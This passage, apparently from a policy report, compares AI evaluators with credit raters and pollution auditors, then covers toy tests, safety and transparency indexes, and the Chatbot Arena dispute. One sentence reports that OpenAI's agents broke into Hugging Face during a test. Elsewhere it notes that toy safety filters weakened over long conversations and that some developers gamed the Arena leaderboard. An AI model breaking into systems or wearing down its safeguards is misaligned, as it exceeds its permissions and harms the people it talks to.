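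Competition seems to have helped in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn's 2009 draft cites research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the only established agency, and other research that found less bias among stock analysts when more of them competed. But investors pay for stock analysts' work, if indirectly, and usually learn within a year whether an earnings forecast was right, neither of which is true of bond ratings.

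Damage to an agency's reputation can even make it more lenient. After a procedural mistake, S&P lost access to a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, compared its later ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same securities and found that S&P had eased its standards. It then won back some of the business. Issuers chose the agencies, so stricter ratings might not have helped S&P regain their favor.

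Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than issuers' fees, and argue that reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay. If a rule requires a fund to hold highly rated securities, its manager has a reason to buy them even without believing the ratings. Both explanations can be true, because such rules make a high rating more valuable to the issuer paying for it.

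### Arthur Andersen's ruin came too late

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had its whole business at stake and failed anyway, which weakens the argument that the rating agencies failed because they had too little to fear. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half for consulting and other non-audit work. If the partners on the account had objected to Enron's bookkeeping, they would have put those fees at risk immediately. Exposure was a more distant risk, and it was spread across the entire firm of about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked for Enron.

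After the fraud came out, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. A jury convicted it in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Bolton and colleagues note that nothing as severe happened to the rating agencies after 2008.

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating a body to oversee auditors of public companies. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, likewise did little to change who paid for credit ratings. The think tank Demos had argued that reform should begin by stopping issuers from picking their raters.

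### An experiment with 473 factories

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tried a reform of this kind with pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. When they designed the experiment with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

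Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to send the regulator a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analyzing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the results.

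The experiment covered all 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, with money raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
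- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

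| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but the remaining cluster in the table shows that some continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms gave false readings when the plant paid them, but reported higher and more accurate pollution levels under the new system, in which someone else paid them and checked their work. This is the study's most useful finding for anyone choosing evaluators, because it means the gain did not depend on finding more honest firms.

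Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A pool would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors, and without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately. Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling but jumped when the accuracy bonus began. This fits the recommendation drawn from race models to reward auditors for being truthful rather than for catching offenders.

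### The regulator behind the audits

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had a record of violations.

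The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and usually remained above the limit. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It could close a plant or order the utility to cut off its electricity, and in the year before the study about one plant in ten had lost its power or water at least once. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, so an honest audit posed little risk to a moderately dirty plant.

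The experiment is strong evidence that better incentives make auditors more truthful, but weaker evidence that truthful reports alone restrain companies. The auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and customers were not involved. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if penalties would cost them more.

Legally requiring audits had not been enough to make them reliable either. Before the reform, plants had to buy an audit, but the regulator considered the reports unreliable and rarely acted on them, which led to a market in cheap certificates. Similarly, rules that required investors to hold highly rated securities created demand for high ratings without ensuring that the ratings were accurate.

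The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, by a tentative estimate. But the experiment lasted only two years. Given more time, plants or auditors might have learned to corrupt the colleges that did the repeat checks.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a bond issuer that chooses and pays its rating agency, or a textile plant that does the same with its auditor. If a developer privately commissions tests from three evaluators and publishes only the most favorable report, readers will be misled even if all three did honest work. The remedy that Bolton and colleagues propose for ratings would also suit AI. Developers would have to disclose every outside test they commission, including those they abandon halfway.

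Pooled funding could separate AI auditors' income from the developers they examine, but random assignment would be harder to copy. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the Gujarat scheme each year, and they all measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. AI has only a few leading developers and few evaluators who can test their models thoroughly, and those evaluators specialize in different dangers. An evaluator with five clients that pay equal fees also loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. The same kind of dependence made large arrangers of mortgage deals so powerful.

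Evaluators in a small market may have more reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that this can improve audits even when clients pay. They add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also think longer assignments would work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator would similarly need time to learn a developer's internal systems.

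A pool also can't give evaluators access to what they need to examine. A pollution auditor can take a sample from a chimney, but an AI evaluator may need an unreleased model, internal records and staff who will answer questions. Even in Gujarat, where plants legally risked closure for not submitting an audit, about 30% submitted none in a given year. The worst polluters may have been especially likely not to submit one.

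The repeat check is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits for AI evaluators to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how much help with a weapon is too much. Their results also depend on skill and effort. If one team gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent and another fails, the second team may just have tried less hard. Because disasters are rare, later events seldom show which reports were right. Evaluating AI is thus more like rating mortgage securities than rating ordinary bonds, and each new model is another product without a track record.

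A second team can check some of an AI evaluator's work. It can run the same fixed set of questions on the same version of a model and compare the scores, or confirm that a developer carried out the tests it reported. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be easiest for this kind of work. But if the bonus covers only what is easy to check, evaluators may neglect the search for dangers that nobody has listed.

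Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that might help with that search. The person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could hide a known fault in an AI model, give the model to several evaluators and see who finds it. The regulator could then judge them against a known answer, although only for the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

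## Public tests of face analysis software and AI toys

An evaluator can buy a publicly sold product, use it as a customer would, and publish the results without the developer's permission. Two researchers did this in 2017 with software that analyzes photographs of faces, and since 2025 a consumer group has done it with talking toys. Some of the companies they criticized changed their products within months, and one toymaker stopped selling within days.

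### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold software that classified people in photographs as male or female. None of the companies reported its software's accuracy on standard tests in its product documentation. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured the accuracy separately for people with lighter and darker skin.

In a photograph collection released by the US government, about 80% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. If software misjudged a third of those women, its overall error rate would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. Buolamwini and Gebru instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, which had many women in parliament and a wide range of skin tones between them. A dermatologist made the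 final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker. They then ran all the portraits through the three products. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
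| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Two of the three products were wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women, while random guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong half the time. A customer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were fit for sale.

The portraits from European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and skin tones varied most. The pattern was the same. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there except on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. The researchers could not establish the cause, because the companies did not disclose which photographs they had trained the software on.

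Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and Microsoft's product did best, which could make readers doubt the result. But the researchers offered their test photographs for download, so anyone with doubts could repeat the test.

### Named and unnamed companies

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions of their software, each within seven months of the first audit. It also tested software from two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women.

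| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The first audit probably had some effect. The companies it named improved quickly, and they improved most on the group for which it had found the most errors. Microsoft also explained publicly how it had changed its training data and testing to make its software work equally well across skin tones.

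Still, the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is only suggestive. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI and had large market shares, and such companies might have improved their software anyway. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by choosing at random which factories got the new audits. Five companies are also too few to rule out chance. A developer that knows which photographs an evaluator uses can tune its software to them, so a better score on official portraits doesn't guarantee the same improvement on ordinary snapshots.

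Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit and guessed that they might be tested next. But six months later, in August 2018, their error rates were close to those that had embarrassed the three companies in that audit. Any worry the audit caused Amazon and Kairos wasn't enough to make them fix the problem by then.

Amazon disputed the findings about Rekognition, NDTV reported. In 2018 it also disputed a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mug shots. It kept selling the software to police until June 2020, when it announced a one-year pause, according to Fortune (2020). IBM had said a few days earlier that it would stop selling facial recognition, and Microsoft soon said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. By then large protests had followed the police killing of George Floyd, and Congress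 was debating police reform. The audits had given critics good evidence for two years, but Amazon paused sales only when the political pressure was much greater. It extended the pause in 2021.

### A teddy bear off sale for less than two weeks

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. In 2025 it ran on an OpenAI model. That November, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that checks toys for hazards every year, included AI toys in its survey for the first time. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) reported that such toys could have disturbing conversations with children. Of the three they tested, Kumma attracted the most attention. It said where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light the matches, and talked at length about sexual fetishes.

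OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, as the article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* recounts. OpenAI told NPR that FoloToy had violated its policies, according to Michigan Public (2025), but did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy then stopped selling all its toys and began a safety review. In an email to supporters, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund called this a "direct result" of its report. The timing makes another explanation unlikely, although a group that depends on donations has a reason to claim credit.

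The pressure on FoloToy seems to have come mainly from OpenAI rather than shoppers. OpenAI could withhold the model that made the bear talk, which threatened FoloToy far more than a few lost sales. Suspending FoloToy probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since it has many larger customers, while doing nothing would have linked its name to a toy that discussed sex with children. An evaluator can therefore influence a small developer through the larger one that supplies it. Influencing OpenAI this way would be harder because it builds its own models.

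The bear was off sale for less than two weeks. In late November, FoloToy said it was gradually restoring sales after what it called a full week of testing and strengthening its safety modules, according to Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*. FoloToy had reviewed its own product, and there is no sign that it had to satisfy an outside evaluator first. It is also unclear what OpenAI required. The bear's online settings offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, but neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale*.

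The repairs seem to have worked. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025, the bear no longer discussed fetishes or explained how to light matches. In PIRG's tests the following November, it cut off inappropriate conversations even after they had gone on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). PIRG reported this improvement in a toy it had condemned a year earlier, which should make its criticism of other toys easier to believe.

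Alilo, which makes a plastic AI bunny for children as young as three, responded less well. PIRG reported in December 2025 that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers, and Alilo told NBC News it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. A year later the bunny was still on sale and still gave such answers, including advice on padded cuffs and floggers. It also suggested where to look for bleach and plastic bags. Both companies got bad publicity, but FoloToy also lost its supplier and stopped its own sales. Two cases are weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that a developer can get through a bad report with a promise if nobody withholds something it needs.

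### Retailers remove the toys

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Alilo's bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, did worst. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives and step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the criticized toys by November 20, within days of the report (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). Other AI toys stayed on sale. On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling any chatbot toy aimed at or likely to be used by children under 16 until independent tests showed it was safe. They had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age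 setting of 16 to 18. Amazon first replied with a general statement that products sold by other companies on its site must follow the law.

About a week later, on December 2, the advocacy group Fairplay announced that Amazon was removing most toys with AI chatbots, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. The toys came from Miko, Curio, Ropet and at least five other brands. Amazon said that companies must now get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. A few of the toys were still listed on Amazon, and eBay had not taken similar action.

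PIRG's tests are the best explanation for the first withdrawals, because the stores removed the toys that PIRG had criticized and left similar ones on sale. The wider removal in December has several possible causes. The coalition's letter came between the two removals, and NBC News had also run tests, in which a plush cat from Contixo described gang rape and executions. A California law was also due to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). The law may have persuaded Amazon that it would soon have to give up part of this business anyway, but a state law taking effect in January doesn't easily explain why Amazon removed toys nationwide in the weeks before Christmas, when they sell best.

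Amazon lost little by dropping AI toys because it sells millions of other things, but the toymakers lost much more. In terms of the race models, the loss from a bad verdict can exceed the gain from selling early when a few retailers control access to customers and lose little by acting on the verdict.

Approval before sale could do more to slow new products than even many reports on earlier ones. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that R.J. Cross, a co-author of PIRG's report, welcomed Kumma's withdrawal but called it "far from a systemic fix." A year later, many more AI toys were on sale. If Amazon's approval process is strict, toymakers will have to fix faults before they can sell to its customers. But Fairplay says it is unclear how the process will work and who will judge the toys. Amazon has not said it will require the independent tests the coalition asked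 for.

### Ratings of companion chatbots

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents. According to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026), the group reported in January 2026 that more than a quarter of the AI toy responses it assessed were unsuitable for children. Ten months later Amazon still listed dozens of AI toys, so the finding had not been enough to make the retailer remove them.

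The organization had already rated companion chatbots, apps designed to act like a friend or romantic partner. In April 2025 it published an assessment, made with Stanford researchers, of three popular ones, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It gave them its worst rating, "unacceptable," for anyone under 18. Testers posing as teenagers had easily drawn the chatbots into sexual role-play and received dangerous advice. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25.

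This was the change recommended in the rating, but it came six months later, when the company faced much stronger pressure. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and other families had followed. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. California's governor signed a law regulating them about two weeks before Character.AI's announcement. The company itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The timing fits the lawsuits and the new law better than it fits the rating, although the rating may have made it harder for the company to argue that its product suited teenagers.

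The effects of the rating and the laws are also hard to separate because Common Sense Media campaigns for legislation. It sponsored a stricter California bill on children's chatbots, which the governor vetoed on the day he signed the milder one. A rating can therefore affect developers by giving lawmakers evidence, even if no parent reads it.

Campaigning can also create ties between an evaluator and the companies it rates. Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI since 2024 on guidance for families, and in January 2026 they jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of AI. Nothing suggests that these ties have softened its ratings, but a critic could reasonably ask whether it would be as hard on OpenAI's products as on those of a company it doesn't work with.

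### What buyers can't test

A public test comes too late for the people a product has already harmed. Garcia's son died in February 2024, fourteen months before Common Sense Media published its rating of Character.AI. Evaluators can find dangers before release only if the developer gives them access to unreleased models.

Evaluators can also see only how a product behaves. In its 2026 tests, PIRG found that a toy rocket from Curio and an electronic pet from Ropet picked up nearby conversation whenever they were on, according to Daily Voice. The pet also photographed a researcher without warning, even in a mode that was supposed to prevent it. But someone who buys a toy can't see who listens to its recordings or how long the company keeps them. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters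 because a user might find a way around the filter.

A product may pass a test only because the evaluator stopped too soon. The safety filters in the panda and the bunny weakened over long conversations, so both toys might have passed a five-minute test. Results also go out of date quickly, because a company can replace the model behind a talking toy overnight without changing anything a shopper would notice. The new model may be better or worse than the one tested.

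### The call for a safe harbor

Anyone who buys a teddy bear can keep it, but a chatbot user depends on an account that the developer can close. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from trying to get around a product's safeguards, which evaluators often have to do. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software could produce near-copies of film scenes. Some researchers also fear lawsuits under laws against hacking or breaking digital locks. People who worry about losing access may test less or keep quiet about what they find.

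In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers asked developers to promise not to sue people who test products in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting faults, and not to close their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants to keep criminals from posing as researchers, and someone outside the company could hear appeals. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Some developers already offered legal protection to people looking for security flaws, but it usually did not cover research on problems such as bias or harmful advice.

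The proposal has made partial progress. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt this kind of AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. They reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from developers' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change. The 2025 California report on frontier AI recommended safe harbors to lawmakers, but the recommendation did not itself protect anyone. As of early December 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed a general safe harbor for AI testing.

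Voluntary promises have gone a little further. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. The promise covers evaluators the developer has given access to, so it offers less protection to someone who tests a product uninvited. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, published a standard statement that developers can adopt to authorize good-faith AI testing and promise not to sue, though a developer with something to hide can decline to adopt it.

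## Company grades and model leaderboards

Some evaluators rank developers against one another instead of testing a single product. A ranking is easy to report, and a company that comes last looks bad even to people who never read the evaluator's methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts grade companies on safety. Separately, a Stanford-led team scores them on openness. Both rankings give companies a reason to be careful, but Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by how much people like their answers, which gives companies a reason to release the next model.

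### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It began grading AI companies in 2024 and now does so twice a year. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute wants to counter that incentive by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, news reports, other groups' safety tests, and a survey that five of the companies answered. The staff sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing.

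Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed.

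| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The three leading companies improved during 2025 but have not improved since. OpenAI's latest drop in grade means little, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The indicators have also changed slightly between editions, with the 2026 edition adding two, on serious incidents and military use.

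No developer seems to have said publicly that its grade led it to change a practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little interest at first. But as chair, Tegmark has a reason to think well of the index, and xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026.

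The grades also responded weakly when companies retreated from promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, the change that matters most for the race. The index's reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these promises. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping its promise in February 2026, and Meta's grade rose.

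Much of this is because the overall score is an average of six domains, and a promise to pause falls mainly under one of them. If the reviewers had lowered Anthropic's safety framework grade by another full letter, the company's overall score would have fallen by a sixth of a point, from 2.66 to about 2.49, which is still a C+.

### Better documents, same conduct

A company can raise its grade from the Future of Life Institute by publishing more, without changing its models or how it tests them. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. In the information-sharing domain, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and signing voluntary codes. A company that went from a D to a B in that domain by publishing documents it already had would raise its overall score by a third of a point, enough to turn a C into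 a C+.

The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort." Some would require substantive changes. Anthropic would have to restore its promise to pause, and OpenAI's leaders would have to give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers. Others, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, could leave a company's conduct unchanged.

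The reviewers look for gaps between documents and conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of minors. The conduct was already public in both cases, and the index can do little about conduct that nobody has exposed. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in happened more than four weeks after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

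A second rating could help if it drew on separate evidence. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that domain and draws on its evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers set the grades. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

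### Graders with known views

The Future of Life Institute has strong opinions about what AI companies should do. Its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists among the institute's projects an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the statement. In February 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

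Several reviewers are well known for similar concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned a UN conference about AI the same week Axios reported the grades. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and they don't appear to have the financial conflict that credit rating agencies had. But a company's lawyer or a skeptical official can still argue that the panel made up its mind before seeing the evidence.

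Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. Mistral has an interest in making this argument, but reviewers who thought open models were safer might have given the company a higher grade.

The panel's views probably matter most in the existential safety domain, so leaving it out is one way to test their effect. By a rough calculation from the published letter grades, Anthropic would rise to about a B−. The order of the companies would stay the same, except that Alibaba Cloud would probably pass Z.ai. This suggests that the panel's views about extreme risks affect how bad the industry looks more than they affect which company comes first. It is only a partial test, because the same people graded the other five domains.

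### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team from Stanford and other universities avoids much of this argument by scoring companies on what they disclose rather than how safe they are. Its index has 100 one-point indicators covering what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much energy it used in the final training run. Two researchers score each indicator separately, then settle any disagreement. Companies can reply before the team publishes the scores.

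When the first edition appeared, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped that comparing companies with their competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency," according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The table gives the results since then.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
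| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a change of method. The team had searched for public information itself in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which it then published. Still, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and that some set up internal procedures for doing so.

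This is better evidence of influence than Tegmark's remark, because the companies made the disclosures in reports they wrote for the index. But the link comes from the evaluators' account, and no company seems to have credited its score. None of the disclosures required a company to delay a model.

Some of the gains disappeared in 2025. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Wan and colleagues report drops of 37 points for Mistral and 14 for OpenAI. Some companies stopped disclosing certain information. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, did not disclose the computing power and energy used for its 2025 model, though it had done so for its model in 2024.

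But the fall in the average exaggerates the decline. The team had made the index harder, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, and they scored poorly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

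The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect they want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a very high one. If so, a ranking can pressure large developers to reach the average, which is low here. The ranking had even less effect on xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each.

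A high score is also weak evidence of safety. IBM got 95 points for disclosing how it built and tested its model, and would have got many of the same points even if the tests had gone badly.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, started in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a request, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests. Arena later became a company and now also sells evaluations to some of the developers whose models it ranks.

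*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests involving 243 models. It found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can raise that score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The luckiest will score about 20 points too high on average. A bond issuer gains the same advantage by asking several rating agencies for grades and hiding the bad ones.

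Singh and colleagues had other complaints:

- Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models that anyone could download had received less than a third between them. The data is valuable because developers can use it to train models to please voters.
- In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.
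- Arena had removed 205 models from its contests, many more than the 47 it officially listed as retired. Removals can make the remaining scores less reliable.

Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models were on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their experience submitting models had prompted the study.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as it had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. By Arena's own analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, and the advantage shrank toward zero as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of contests. Arena also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, rather than Arena's own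 voters. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators called adapting models to what millions of people prefer "a positive thing."

Arena is probably right that luck has a small effect once enough people have voted on the released model. But the score is least reliable at launch, when reporters and customers are most interested in it. New votes also don't correct the score of a model that is better only at pleasing voters.

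The problem had appeared a few weeks earlier with Meta's Llama 4. A special version of the model reached second place, but the public version lacked its chatty, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labeled the entry "experimental," but Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. Arena also promised to update its rules.

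Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it said it would mark retired models. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. Arena has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. Developers must now confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

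Above all, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result, including those of private versions. Arena still lists only publicly available models, so a developer can keep its weaker versions hidden.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

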